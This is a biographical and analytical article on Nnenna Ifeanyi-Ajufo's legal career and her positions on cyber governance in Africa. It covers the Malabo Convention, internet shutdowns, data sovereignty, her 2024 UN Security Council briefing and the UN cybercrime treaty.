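# Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo: career and public positions on cyber and AI governance in Africa

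## Legal training and the path to a chair at Leeds Beckett

Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo is a lawyer who trained in Nigeria and is now Professor of Law and Technology at Leeds Beckett University. Her staff page, *Professor Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo*, still listed that post in August 2026. She works on the law of digital technology, mostly in Africa and mostly where it relates to security and human rights. She has been vice-chair of the African Union's expert group on cybersecurity since 2019, and in November 2025 she became technical adviser to the Union's advisory group on artificial intelligence. She is important to AI governance because this advisory work lets her put her views on how African states should regulate technology directly to the officials who work on the continent's common positions.

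The African Union (AU) is an organisation of 55 African states. Its secretariat, the African Union Commission in Addis Ababa, prepares policies and treaties. The AU Peace and Security Council, a smaller body of member states, decides on conflict and security. An AU treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so advisers at this level have to rely on persuasion. Ifeanyi-Ajufo does most of this work in cyber governance, which covers the laws, institutions and international cooperation that states and others use to regulate conduct and security online. It includes both national laws against computer fraud and United Nations talks about what one state may do to another's networks.

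### From Abuja to technology law

Ifeanyi-Ajufo earned a law degree (LLB) from the University of Abuja in 2005, according to Swansea University, a later employer. She completed her training for practice at the Nigerian Law School in 2006 and joined the Nigerian bar. In 2009 she gained a master's degree (LLM) in International Information Technology Law, with distinction, from Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen. A Doctor of Laws degree (LLD) in international law from the University of Johannesburg followed in 2018. The LLD is a research doctorate in South Africa, though in Britain it is often honorary. She also holds an MA in African Studies from the University of Ghana and a Postgraduate Certificate in International Academic Practice, a university teaching qualification, from Lancaster University. She had both by January 2021, when the *African Customary Law Conference* (2021) programme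 included them in her biography.

Ifeanyi-Ajufo moved from general law to technology between the bar and her LLM. In an interview for Leeds Beckett University's *LBU Research Voices* (2025), she recalled working for a civil society organisation while studying, and for a telecoms firm before her master's degree. But she credits a third job with changing her direction. In 2007 the Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a network of campaigning organisations that supports the court in The Hague, hired her as a research assistant in its office for English-speaking Africa.

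Her work there was human rights research, in which she used information and communication technologies (ICTs: computers, phones and the networks that join them) as tools. She told the interviewer for Leeds Beckett University's *Welcome to our new Professor of Law and Technology* (2024) that she was "intrigued at the impact I could make" in such research by using them. She became convinced that technology would matter to protecting human rights generally, so she applied for the Aberdeen course. She was recalling this sixteen years later, but an earlier biography from the African Centre of International Criminal Justice, where she was a senior research fellow, gives the same order of events.

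Ifeanyi-Ajufo first approached technology as something useful that many people lacked, and she began by asking whether they had a legal right to it. Many other lawyers first encounter technology as a threat, for instance to privacy.

### Access to technology as a derived right

The Aberdeen course included a module on international human rights law, and in her LLM thesis she argued that access to ICTs should be a "derivative" of the existing human rights framework. She set out the case in an August 2013 article, *Human Rights and Access to Information and Communication Technologies*, which gave her affiliation as the law faculty of Baze University in Abuja. A 132-page book on the same question came out that year. Spetsmann-Kunkel and Marten reprinted the article in *Barrierefreier Zugang und Nutzungsgrenzen*, a course reader for the distance-learning university in Hagen, Germany.

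Her main argument is that access to ICTs follows from the right to development, which international law already recognises. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights included that right in 1981, and the UN General Assembly declared it an inalienable human right in 1986. She writes that development now requires ICTs, which have become what electricity was to industrial economies. In her view, a country cannot develop without them, and a person who lacks them cannot take much part in whatever development there is.

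She also makes a shorter argument. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights contains much the same right and, unlike the Declaration, is part of a binding treaty. ICTs are plainly a benefit of science. She thinks no treaty names them because the people who wrote down the rights to education and housing could not have foreseen the internet.

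Ifeanyi-Ajufo argues that calling access a right changes who has to justify themselves. Under what she calls a human rights-based approach, one identifies who holds the right and who owes the duty, then checks whether those who owe it have fulfilled it. Charity does not meet that standard, because nobody can hold a donor to account for stopping. She proposes that governments pass framework laws on ICTs, make telecoms companies spend part of their revenue on reaching people without access, teach digital skills in schools, and fix the electricity supply, without which the other measures would be useless. She asks for free access only in some circumstances.

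In the article's passage on trust, she writes that people avoid ICTs because they fear fraud, identity theft and intrusion into their privacy, and that governments therefore have a duty to regulate the online world so that people can use it safely. This was one of many recommendations in 2013, but online security has since become her main subject.

She answers two objections. One is that poor countries should see to health, schools and electricity first. Drawing on the sociologist Manuel Castells, she replies that a country without an economy based on ICTs has little chance of earning the money for any of these. The other objection is that the right to development is too vague for a court to apply. She follows the legal scholar Holger Hestermeyer, who points out that courts regularly apply vague notions such as "good faith", and that a duty to realise a right gradually still requires concrete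 steps within a reasonable time.

That reply is sound, but the cases she adds are weaker than she suggests. In the dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a dam on the Danube, the International Court of Justice relied on sustainable development, a principle for reconciling economic growth with the environment, and did not enforce anyone's right to development. In the case against Nigeria that she cites, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found violations of the rights to health and to a clean environment, which are also distinct from the right to development. A better precedent existed by then. In a ruling made public in 2010, the Commission found that Kenya had violated the right to development of the Endorois, a people the state had evicted from their land.

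Most readers will first think of a different objection, that a technology is a means to a right and not itself a right. Nobody infers a right to a typewriter from the right to a fair trial, however useful typewriters once were to defence lawyers. Because tools go out of date, a law that protects the tool may end up protecting the wrong thing.

Calling the right "derivative" partly answers the objection, because Ifeanyi-Ajufo then need not claim that a phone has the standing of liberty or life, only that whoever owes a right also owes any means without which it cannot be exercised. She also grants that "mere access alone would not solve problems", since people need the skill to use what they have. Her argument then depends on how necessary the technology is, which varies a good deal even among her own examples. She imagines a mother in Nkporo, a village in south-eastern Nigeria, with a sick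 child and no way to ring the nearest rural hospital. The mother's right is to medical care. A phone adds little to that right if a nurse lives next door. If the hospital is hours away, the phone may be most of what the right amounts to in practice, and a derived right to one looks quite reasonable. But Ifeanyi-Ajufo also says in the article that poor people should be able to shop online and that children are entitled to ICTs for gaming as well as for learning, and it is hard to see which established right would fail without online shopping.

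The comparison with electricity also raises a problem for the argument. Electricity is at least as necessary to development as the internet, yet the two human rights covenants do not list it as a right. Either the argument also establishes a right to electricity, and presumably to roads, or being essential to development is not enough to make something a right. Ifeanyi-Ajufo could accept the first option, but the list of derived rights would then be long, and a government with little money would still have to decide which to honour first, a problem that calling something a right was supposed to settle.

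Her doctoral thesis at Johannesburg gave the claim a second footing, in freedom of information. This seems to me the firmer of the two.

 

A right to internet access based on freedom of information requires less of the state than one based on development, because a government can respect it simply by leaving the network switched on, without having to build one. The law has moved roughly towards this less demanding basis. Lawal, Ola and Chuma-Okoro (2025), in *Towards the recognition of internet access as a human right in Nigeria*, report that Nigeria, like many countries, still does not formally recognise internet access as a human right. They also find growing support worldwide for treating access as integral to other rights, such as freedom of expression, at a time when governments commonly shut the internet down. That is a derivative right in Ifeanyi-Ajufo's sense, though it rests more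 on expression than on development.

### University posts

Ifeanyi-Ajufo taught in Nigeria and Ghana before she moved to Britain. In Ghana she lectured in law at Lancaster University's campus and taught cyber crime, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo*. She has said that she began publishing early in those years, and went to events where she was not a speaker just to hear others in the field.

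Her first British post was as Senior Lecturer in Law and Technology at Swansea University. Chatham House's *Nnenna Ifeanyi-Ajufo* dates it from 2019 to 2022. At Swansea she designed an LLM module on intellectual property, law and technology, and in 2020 the Africa Legal Innovation Awards named her among 50 people leading legal innovation on the continent. At the customary law conference of January 2021 she spoke on what technology might mean for African customary law, a topic closer to her Ghanaian MA than to the work she is now known for.

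At Swansea, Ifeanyi-Ajufo also returned to her interest in the International Criminal Court. The African Centre of International Criminal Justice lists the use of blockchain in prosecuting international crimes and the admissibility of digital evidence among her interests from that period. A blockchain is a record shared across many computers so that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. An investigator who films the site of a massacre can store a digital fingerprint of the file on a blockchain, and a court can check years later that the file hasn't changed. The check cannot rule out that the original film was staged or misleading, so judges would still need witnesses and context.

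She was also interested in extending the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, to cybercrime. This idea is more ambitious and harder to defend, because the statute covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, while most cybercrime is theft or fraud. It is attractive because cybercrime easily crosses borders that limit the police. But the court takes on few cases and depends on states to make its arrests, so it would be poorly suited to dealing with online fraud. Extending the statute makes more sense for attacks as damaging as existing international crimes, such as disabling hospitals in a war, though prosecutors could argue that it already covers some of those.

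In 2022 Ifeanyi-Ajufo moved to Buckinghamshire New University as Associate Professor and Head of Law, an appointment she says she had not expected to get. She then took her first full professorship, in technology law, at the University of Bradford. She joined Leeds Law School, part of Leeds Beckett University, in November 2023, which suggests that she held the Bradford chair for less than a year. Chatham House omits Bradford from its list of her posts, but she names it in her 2024 interview with Leeds Beckett. The Commonwealth Secretariat (2024) still gave Bradford as her affiliation in June 2024, when it listed her on the editorial board of its cybercrime journal.

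She went from senior lecturer to professor in about four years, and told Leeds Beckett University that she had not seen herself "getting here so quickly". She credits supportive managers and the example of Black women who already held chairs in Britain. She also thinks her outside work, which included a fellowship at Harvard, helped because universities value research that changes policy.

At Leeds Beckett she leads the module on legal technology and has brought in guest lecturers to teach on it. The module has a public blog, and its topics include the legal risks of artificial intelligence, liability for harm it causes, and its effect on the legal profession (Leeds Beckett University, 2025).

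## The argument about cyber governance in Africa

In 2013 Ifeanyi-Ajufo wanted African governments to regulate the online world so that people would trust it enough to use it. Ten years later she complained that they had agreed to many rules but carried out few of them. She explains why in *Cyber governance in Africa* (2023), an article in the journal *Policy Design and Practice* that is the fullest statement of her position.

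The AU adopted a cybersecurity treaty, the Malabo Convention, in 2014. In 2018 it made cybersecurity a flagship project of Agenda 2063, its long-term development plan, and in 2020 it adopted a Digital Transformation Strategy that makes governments responsible for a secure online environment. But a treaty or strategy changes little in a country until the government writes it into law and enforces it. Ifeanyi-Ajufo thinks politics, claims of sovereignty and weak capacity hinder this.

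She uses "politics" to mean mainly that the member states want different things and nobody can make them agree. The regional blocs also act independently. The West African bloc, ECOWAS, issued a directive on cybercrime in 2011, and the southern African bloc, SADC, issued a model law in 2012. Neither bloc has any enforceable duty to the AU Commission. Foreign alliances matter too. When she wrote, only about five African states had ratified the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, yet 32 had voted for a Russian-backed UN resolution on the subject in 2018. She attributes such votes to the compromises and returned favours of ordinary diplomacy.

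On sovereignty, she argues that governments used to controlling everything on their territory find a borderless network hard to accept, and that colonial history makes them suspicious of outside help. She shares some of this suspicion, because most digital technology comes from abroad and its design may reflect foreign interests, and because training that donors provide as charity can leave a country dependent on them. But she thinks states that lack the means to control the internet would gain more from cooperating than from trying to control it.

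As evidence on capacity, she notes that 29 of 54 African countries had cybersecurity legislation and 17 had a national cybersecurity strategy, but only three of those strategies met minimum criteria. She adds that lawmakers who do not know the field often copy Western statutes that their own institutions cannot apply. She concludes that international norms for how states should behave online are "largely theoretical in an African context".

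Orji (2018), in *The African Union Convention on Cybersecurity*, had already blamed slow ratification and poor regional coordination for the treaty's lack of effect. Ifeanyi-Ajufo adds an account of why states behave this way, but she overstates Africa's lack of capacity. She concludes that it is "literally impossible" for Africa to take an effective part in international discussions. Her evidence is a 2001 comparison by Manuel Castells, that Manhattan or Tokyo had more telephone lines than all of sub-Saharan Africa, although Orji had cited a forecast of 725 million African mobile subscribers by 2020.

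### The Malabo Convention

The Malabo Convention covers three subjects that other regions deal with in separate laws. The part on electronic transactions sets rules for online trade and contracts. The part on personal data requires each state to create an independent data protection authority and apply principles such as consent and collecting no more data than the purpose requires. The part on cybersecurity requires states to outlaw computer crimes and adapt older offences, such as theft and fraud, to computers. Kandolo (2025), in *La ratification par la RDC de la Convention de Malabo*, stresses that the convention is a framework, meant chiefly to make governments legislate and not to give citizens rights they can invoke directly.

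The idea for the Convention dates from a 2009 AU declaration. Officials drafted the text in 2011, and AU leaders adopted it in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, on 27 June 2014. It needed 15 ratifications to enter into force. Senegal deposited the first in August 2016 and Mauritania the fifteenth on 9 May 2023, according to the African Union's status list (2024). The Convention entered into force on 8 June 2023. Ifeanyi-Ajufo's article, which described it as still pending, had appeared online less than three weeks earlier.

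The Convention needed only 15 of 55 states to ratify it to take effect, but it helps against cross-border crime only between states that have joined it. An investigator in Ghana who traces stolen money to an account in Lagos cannot use the Convention to get Nigeria's help while Nigeria is not a party. Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and South Africa, four of the continent's biggest economies, had not joined in 2023.

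Sources disagree on how many states have joined since:

| Source | Date | States |
|---|---|---|
| African Union | July 2024 | 16 |
| Kandolo | June 2025 | 19 |
| Chatham House | October 2025 | 16 |
| Youth Democracy Cohort | 2026 | 20 |

The lower figure in Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) probably comes from an older list, since the Democratic Republic of the Congo had deposited its ratification that June. The figure of 20 is the best available because it is the most recent and fits Kandolo's count, although it comes from a campaign page, Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention*. Some of the confusion arises because a state is bound only when it deposits its documents with the AU, often long after the announcement at home. The Congolese National Assembly, for example, gave its approval in April 2023, more than two years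 before the deposit. *Madagascar Joins the Malabo Convention on Cyber Security* (Quenum, 2024) reported an accession that does not appear on the AU's list from the following week.

Of the four big absentees, South Africa signed the Malabo Convention in 2023 and Nigeria signed in January 2024, but neither had ratified it by July 2024. Egypt had not signed by then. Kenya's Cabinet approved the treaty in 2025, but the National Assembly had still not done so in September 2026, according to *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (Naliaka, 2026).

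In an undated interview for Oxford University's Global Economic Governance programme, Ifeanyi-Ajufo said the major powers' absence from the Convention showed a lack of capacity to implement it. The interview must be from the second half of 2023, since she treats the Convention as in force and calls a 2022 summit "last year". But Niger, Guinea and Mozambique ratified the Convention, while Egypt, Kenya and South Africa did not, despite having far more lawyers, engineers and money, which suggests that capacity is not the reason. A likelier reason, which Naliaka reports from a policy brief on Kenya, is a widespread belief that Kenyan law is already more modern than the Convention.

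The treaty's three-in-one design makes this worse, because most states have separate laws on data protection and cybercrime. Ifeanyi-Ajufo's article calls the combination a setback, though it also praises the treaty's broad scope. EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force* gives Article 2 as an example of a clash with national law, saying it would abolish gambling. This misreads the provision, which only excludes gambling from the online trade that states must allow to operate freely. The post is more convincing when it calls on member states to review the treaty because the text dates from 2011, and to decide, for instance, whether to criminalise ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

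It is also unclear how much ratification would achieve. Ifeanyi-Ajufo writes that it "could be a panacea for a united continent", but her own examples count against this. In the Oxford interview she cites Senegal's ratification as a sign of commitment, yet in a 2023 piece for The Conversation she lists Senegal among countries that had recently shut down or restricted the internet. Senegal cut mobile data again that summer, within weeks of the Convention's entry into force. Kandolo notes that a ministerial order in Congo had given the data protection authority's powers to the telecoms regulator, which may not be independent enough to satisfy the treaty. The Convention has no monitoring body that could object to such measures. allAfrica's 2025 report from the Gambia describes hopes that ratification will curb state surveillance, but the Youth Democracy Cohort, which also wants states to ratify,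 concedes that the Convention's wording leaves room for repression.

Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu goes further in allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), arguing that Africa has enough legal frameworks but lacks institutions that can work together under pressure. The main example is Operation Serengeti 2.0, coordinated by INTERPOL, the international police organisation. Between June and August 2025, police from 18 African countries and Britain made 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million. Skweyiya-Gushu wants regular continental exercises in which police, banks and phone companies practise responding to a simulated attack, for example on mobile money. Ifeanyi-Ajufo also asks for capacity building, so they differ mainly on priorities. The evidence so far better supports Skweyiya-Gushu's position, though police still need lawful powers and admissible evidence, and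 a treaty can provide a common basis for both.

### Net nationalism and cyber-militarisation

Ifeanyi-Ajufo is harsher about governments that do act on cybersecurity but use it against their own citizens. In *Net Politics in Africa*, a 2021 EU Cyber Direct blog post, she called this "net nationalism". A net nationalist government tries to run the internet within its borders by itself, often through indiscriminate laws, and expects citizens' behaviour online to suit its interests. In the later Oxford interview, she spoke of "cyber-militarisation", which means treating cybersecurity as a matter of state security and neglecting the dangers citizens face. The two terms describe much the same conduct, but the newer one is slightly misleading because soldiers need not be involved. Nigeria's Twitter ban, for example, was announced by the information minister and carried out by phone companies.

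Her main examples are that ban, which ran from June 2021 to January 2022, and internet shutdowns. Her 2021 post cites reports of 12 partial or total shutdowns in 2017, 20 in 2018 and 25 in 2019. Tanzania restricted access during its 2020 elections, and Uganda and Zambia did so during theirs in 2021. She thinks such measures weaken security because a state that acts alone gets less help from others in tracing criminals and obtaining evidence abroad. She could have added, more simply, that security engineers count availability as part of security, and that a shutdown does the same damage as a successful attack to a trader who relies on mobile money.

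The governments have a better case than she allows. Nigeria fought a civil war over secession that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and its government said Twitter was hosting activity "capable of undermining Nigeria's corporate existence". Twitter had just deleted a post by the president under its own rules, and it had no office in Nigeria that could be held to account. Blocking the service was one of the few ways the government could put pressure on the company, and it partly worked. When Nigeria lifted the ban, it said Twitter had agreed to open an office and pay tax there. Where police are few and a rumour can start a riot within hours, an official may sincerely believe that a short shutdown will save lives.

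But that argument justifies only a brief and narrow measure. Nigeria cut off every user for seven months and threatened to prosecute anyone who bypassed the block. Elections can be violent, but they are also when a government gains most from silencing its critics.

The ECOWAS Court of Justice, whose rulings bind the bloc's members, has sided with users several times. In June 2020 it ruled against Togo over an internet shutdown during protests in 2017. Togo pleaded national security, but the court found that no national law authorised the shutdown. The court also called internet access a "derivative right" that serves freedom of expression, which is close to what Ifeanyi-Ajufo had argued as a student. Also in 2020, it told Nigeria to repeal or amend part of its Cybercrime Act that threatened free expression, and in July 2022 it held Nigeria's Twitter ban unlawful. The African Commission on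 Human and Peoples' Rights had declared in 2019 that states should not disrupt people's internet access.

Still, governments could get around the Togo ruling by passing a law that authorises shutdowns and then arguing that it is necessary. Compliance is also slow. Nigeria, for example, did not amend the Cybercrime Act until 2024. Ifeanyi-Ajufo wrote in 2021 that "court decisions in Africa have not served as deterrents."

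She often says that governments which shut down the internet have misunderstood cybersecurity. This seems too kind, because in one post that makes this point she also accuses them of looking for ways to "quash political dissent", and a government that does this knows what it is doing. Her remedies of training and shared standards help officials who are mistaken, but they could make a government that wants to silence people better at it.

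She also points to foreign influence. In the interview she said that African states often align with Russia and China and adopt their ideas of digital sovereignty along with Chinese equipment. She added that Russia had even spoken for Burkina Faso in UN negotiations. This influence may explain why governments use the language of digital sovereignty, but a ruler facing a close election has reason to shut down the internet without Russian encouragement.

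### Data centres and digital sovereignty

The Oxford interviewer also asked about foreign investment in data centres, saying that Africa would probably get about 700 new ones over the next decade. Ifeanyi-Ajufo asked who would benefit. She said that if companies build them to serve outside interests and leave no new capacity behind, one could call it "data colonialism". She added that African leaders may readily share national data with companies such as Google, and that foreign firms often run election systems and keep the data abroad.

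One response is data localisation, a rule that data about a country's people or government must stay on servers inside the country. Senegal has been moving its government data home with Chinese support. Ifeanyi-Ajufo doubts that full localisation is achievable, because foreign companies own most of the technology, many uses of data cross borders, and cooperation on security means that outsiders will see some of it anyway. But she thinks states should keep sensitive government data at home, especially electoral data, and build the skills to look after it.

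Others in the same interview series put more weight on sovereignty. Mandira Bagwandeen, who lectures on Africa's ties with China, warned that the dominance of foreign companies could affect a country's digital sovereignty. Bulelani Jili, a doctoral fellow at Harvard, described digital sovereignty as an effort to reassert the state's authority over cyberspace, but noted that private companies own the networks. The best argument for this view is that a country acquires capacity by running its own systems, so it cannot wait for capacity before it claims control. Engineers learn on local servers, and local firms grow if the state gives them its business. Storing records locally also lets a hospital reach them when undersea cables break, as several did off West Africa in March 2024.

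These are good reasons to build local data centres but weaker reasons to forbid storage abroad. A ban raises costs for small firms and does not guarantee control of the data, because who builds and maintains a server can matter more than which country it is in. Ifeanyi-Ajufo herself mentioned reports that servers in the AU's Chinese-built headquarters in Addis Ababa had secretly sent data to China. She dated the incident to 2019, but Le Monde had published the allegation in January 2018, relying on unnamed sources, and both China and the chair of the AU Commission denied it. If the allegation was true, keeping the servers in the AU's own building did not protect the data.

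Her exception for electoral data is in some tension with her criticism of cyber-militarisation. Storing the voter roll within the country protects it from foreign companies, but may also put it within reach of a government that shuts down the internet on polling day. The proposal makes sense where an independent electoral commission holds the data and courts can inspect it. Elsewhere, the data might be safer on a server abroad.

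### The Common African Position and the later talks

The AU made more progress with the Common African Position, which needs no ratification. Adopted in January 2024, it sets out how international law applies to states' conduct in cyberspace. Under its strict view of sovereignty, a state acts unlawfully if it enters computer systems on another state's territory without permission, even if it does no damage. The Position also affirms that human rights law applies online. Nobody can enforce it, but a government that cites it against foreign hackers would be inconsistent if it ignored it when cutting off its own citizens' internet access.

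Ifeanyi-Ajufo called it "a very positive step" the following month in Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024), and again urged the big states to ratify the Malabo Convention. Her main worry was that the AU Peace and Security Council had led the work, having taken charge of cybersecurity after attacks in 2023 on the AU Commission, Kenyan government systems and Nigerian election infrastructure. She warned that the agenda could become "a mere extension of regional military influence in cyberspace", and wanted civil society, companies and ordinary citizens to have a say, as Article 26 of the convention provides.

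By then she had also become more hopeful about African diplomacy. The 2023 article describes a continent largely absent from UN discussions. Only nine African countries had sat since 2004 on the expert group that drafted norms for states. In 2024 she wrote that this seemed to have changed, with Algeria chairing the negotiations on a UN cybercrime treaty. Algeria's role fits Africa Portal's (2023) advice that African states should join such talks while they build capacity instead of waiting until they have it. It also shows that her "literally impossible" was wrong. She returned to cyber diplomacy in a 2025 chapter for the publisher Palgrave.

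Ifeanyi-Ajufo argued against a military approach to cybersecurity in *Cybersecurity across borders*, a talk for a general audience on Leeds Beckett University's website. She gave it just after the UN cybercrime negotiations ended. She pointed out that Costa Rica has no army, yet a cyberattack there forced the government to shut down systems, at a cost she put at $30 million a day. She said cybersecurity policy "must be people centred". She still worried about sovereignty, because weaker states depend on a few powerful ones for security technology and take on the vulnerabilities and priorities that come with it.

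The main change in the talk is that she asks more of companies, whereas her earlier work on cyber governance puts most of the duties on governments. She wants the law to oblige technology firms to build in security, privacy and human rights from the start, because she does not trust corporate social responsibility to achieve it. African states would struggle to enforce this, since most of the firms are based elsewhere.

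## Advisory posts, fellowships and the briefing to the UN Security Council

Ifeanyi-Ajufo has presented her views on cyber governance to governments mostly through advisory posts that carry no formal power. The longest-running is with the African Union Cyber Security Experts Group, where she has been vice-chair since December 2019.

### The AU cyber experts group

The AU Executive Council, made up of member states' foreign ministers, endorsed the group's creation in January 2018, according to Cyber Policy Portal's *Africa Cybersecurity Collaboration and Coordination Committee*. The AU Commission then called for experts to join, offering renewable terms of up to two years (African Union, 2018). Members are volunteers who serve in a personal capacity.

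The group can only advise, and cannot inspect a government's systems or require a government to do anything. It answers member states' questions about privacy and data protection, and its other tasks include designing a training model that any state can adapt and planning awareness campaigns for schools and small businesses. CircleID's *Cyberspace Security in Africa* (2020) adds that the group should propose ways to improve security professionals' skills, for instance through certification, and help states cooperate internationally.

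Ten experts from the AU's five regions attended the first meeting, held in Addis Ababa in December 2019 (African Union, 2019). In their closing statement, quoted by CGTN Africa, they said that Africans "need to articulate our own Philosophy, Ethics, Policy, Strategies". African Union Commission slides from August 2023 list nine members and one empty seat. Ifeanyi-Ajufo is one of two specialists in cyber legislation, and the other members come from academia, policy, law enforcement and the teams that respond to cyberattacks.

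The group's achievements are hard to judge because little of its advice seems to be public. The AU's most substantial text on cyberspace since 2019, the Common African Position, came mainly from other bodies. According to Digital Watch's *African Union submits position on international law to OEWG*, the AU Peace and Security Council and the AU Commission on International Law led that work, which included training more than 200 African diplomats and experts. Members of the experts group may have helped, and officials often take private advice without crediting it. But the case for Ifeanyi-Ajufo's influence on AU policy rests more on her access to officials than on any document the group has published.

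### The Security Council briefing

On 20 June 2024 Ifeanyi-Ajufo briefed the UN Security Council on threats in cyberspace. South Korea, which held the presidency that month, convened the meeting, the Council's second formal one on the subject. The other outside speaker was Stéphane Duguin, head of the CyberPeace Institute, a Swiss organisation that gives non-profits free cybersecurity help. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9662nd meeting* (2024), lists Ifeanyi-Ajufo under her university post, so she spoke as an expert rather than as the AU's representative.

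She began with what the AU had done. She said it had made cybersecurity a flagship project after its Peace and Security Council first discussed international law in cyberspace in November 2022, but the project dates from 2018. The correct order would have supported her argument, because it shows that the AU treated cybersecurity as part of development before its security body took over, which is the change she worries about.

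As evidence of the threat, she cited attacks on the AU Commission's headquarters that had disrupted its email. She also cited a July 2023 attack on eCitizen, Kenya's online platform for public services, which cut off access to more than 5,000 services, and an attack on the network of Malawi's immigration service, which forced the government to stop issuing passports.

She also cited an announcement by the Communications Authority of Kenya that the country had recorded 860 million cyberattacks in 2023, or about 27 per second. A figure this high makes sense only if it includes every event that monitoring software flags, such as automated scans and password guesses, most of which do no harm. The UN press summary, *Digital Breakthroughs Must Serve Betterment of People, Planet, Speakers Tell Security Council*, said that all 860 million attacks targeted critical infrastructure, but Ifeanyi-Ajufo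 had said this only of the sophisticated ones. The eCitizen attack is much better evidence of harm because it left people unable to use the services.

A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for the attacks in Kenya. Ifeanyi-Ajufo said that such cases blur the line between state and private action, and some security researchers suspected that Russia was behind this one. But four months later, American prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group. If the prosecutors are right, a very small group blocked thousands of Kenyan government services, and Kenya needed better defences and police cooperation more than new rules between states.

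She also told the Council that states violate human rights "under the pretext of cybersecurity" when they shut down the internet, especially during armed conflicts. She went beyond her earlier writing on elections and protests by arguing that wartime shutdowns had also prevented effective humanitarian action. Aid workers need phones to learn where people are and what they lack, and families may depend on mobile money to buy food.

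Her argument is harder to make for war than for elections, because an army may have a real military reason to cut a network that its enemy uses to direct fire. But a blackout across a whole region also cuts off civilians and hospitals, and the laws of war require the parties to let impartial relief through. Ifeanyi-Ajufo named no government, as is usual for an invited speaker, but this made her criticism easy to ignore. She has continued to speak on the subject, including on the BBC's *Focus on Africa* in February 2026, when she discussed Gabon's suspension of social media.

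Her proposals were a mixture of practical help and new rules:

- The Council should find a way to track threats region by region, perhaps through a working group on peace and security in cyberspace.
- Regions that lack incident response teams, the specialists who contain an attack and restore systems, should get them, along with contact points that answer at any hour.
- Regional cybersecurity centres should share information across borders.
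- States need clear guidelines on the use of force, armed attack and self-defence in cyberspace.

The last of these is the most ambitious. The UN Charter lets a state defend itself against an armed attack, but governments disagree about when a cyber operation counts as one. If malware shuts down a hospital and patients die, only some would treat it like a bombing. Agreed guidelines could stop a government from retaliating with missiles for something the other side regards as spying. They would also limit the Council's five permanent members, several of which have powerful offensive cyber forces and any of which can veto a resolution.

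Almost 70 speakers took part in the debate. African states disagreed about whether the Council should be involved. The Gambia, Sierra Leone and Mozambique wanted it involved. Egypt said the Council should not act as a legislature for the whole UN membership, and that the General Assembly was the better place. Brazil agreed. Russia objected that moving the subject to the Council would shut out every state without a seat there.

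Russia has its own reasons for keeping the Council out, but the objection is a good one, particularly for Africa, which has no permanent seat. The Africa Center (2024) notes that African states had helped to move the UN's cybersecurity talks from an expert group of 15 to 25 countries to a working group open to all. A Council working group would have narrowed participation again. Ifeanyi-Ajufo's practical proposals avoid this problem, because response teams and regional centres don't need the Council to write rules.

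The Council does not appear to have taken up any of her proposals. Instead, the General Assembly created the Global Mechanism, the first permanent UN body on cybersecurity and international security, on 5 December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. The Mechanism replaced the open working group, in which Ifeanyi-Ajufo had been an AU delegate.

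### The UN cybercrime convention

Ifeanyi-Ajufo was also an AU delegate to the talks on a UN cybercrime convention, a treaty that obliges states to outlaw certain computer crimes and help each other collect electronic evidence. She could contribute to the talks and advise African governments, but the AU had no vote.

In *Africa and the UN Cybercrime Convention Process*, slides for an April workshop, Ifeanyi-Ajufo (2024) explains why many of those governments welcomed the treaty. European states had largely written the older Budapest Convention before African states could take part. African countries took part in the UN negotiations from the first draft, with Algeria as chair and Egypt and Nigeria among the vice-chairs. The number of African countries attending rose from 25 at the first session to 35 at the sixth. The draft also promised technical help for developing countries, and many African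 states thought the Malabo Convention inadequate.

But she doubted that African states would have the capacity to carry out the treaty. It relies on countries sending each other data as evidence, and richer countries already have enforceable laws to protect that data. A state without such laws might hand over its citizens' records with few limits on what happened to the data.

She also expected a dispute over which crimes to include. Many African governments wanted to cover online hate speech, defamation and disinformation. A broad list would let police cooperate on more cases, but governments also use these offences against critics, as she describes in her work on net nationalism. In her slides, she asks whether African states would see a narrow list as beneficial, without answering. The negotiators compromised by keeping the list fairly short but letting states request electronic evidence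 for any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government can therefore still request evidence under a speech law with a penalty that severe, though other states may refuse.

A stronger claim about these talks is that many African states leaned towards Russia and China on the human rights clause. The best evidence for this is indirect. African states supported the Russian-backed resolution of 2018, about 30 of them voted in 2019 for the resolution that set up the negotiations, and their wish for a broad list of crimes was close to Russia's position. But a state could vote to begin talks without opposing human rights, and the slides list several other reasons for wanting a treaty.

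A later vote counts against the claim. At the end of the talks in August 2024, Iran tried to delete a paragraph stating that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights. Russia, Sudan and Libya supported the deletion, but it failed by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Even if all 23 votes for deletion came from African states, most of the continent's 54 UN members did not vote for it, though some may have abstained.

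The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and more than 60 states signed. But it takes effect only 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Ratification could take years, as it did for the Malabo Convention.

### The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise

Ifeanyi-Ajufo has had a more practical role as chair of the cybercrime working group at the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), a network based in the Netherlands that coordinates training and other help with cybersecurity. GFCE's *Cybercrime* lists Kenya, Nigeria, Britain, the United States, INTERPOL and several companies among the group's members. The chair is neutral and represents no government or firm.

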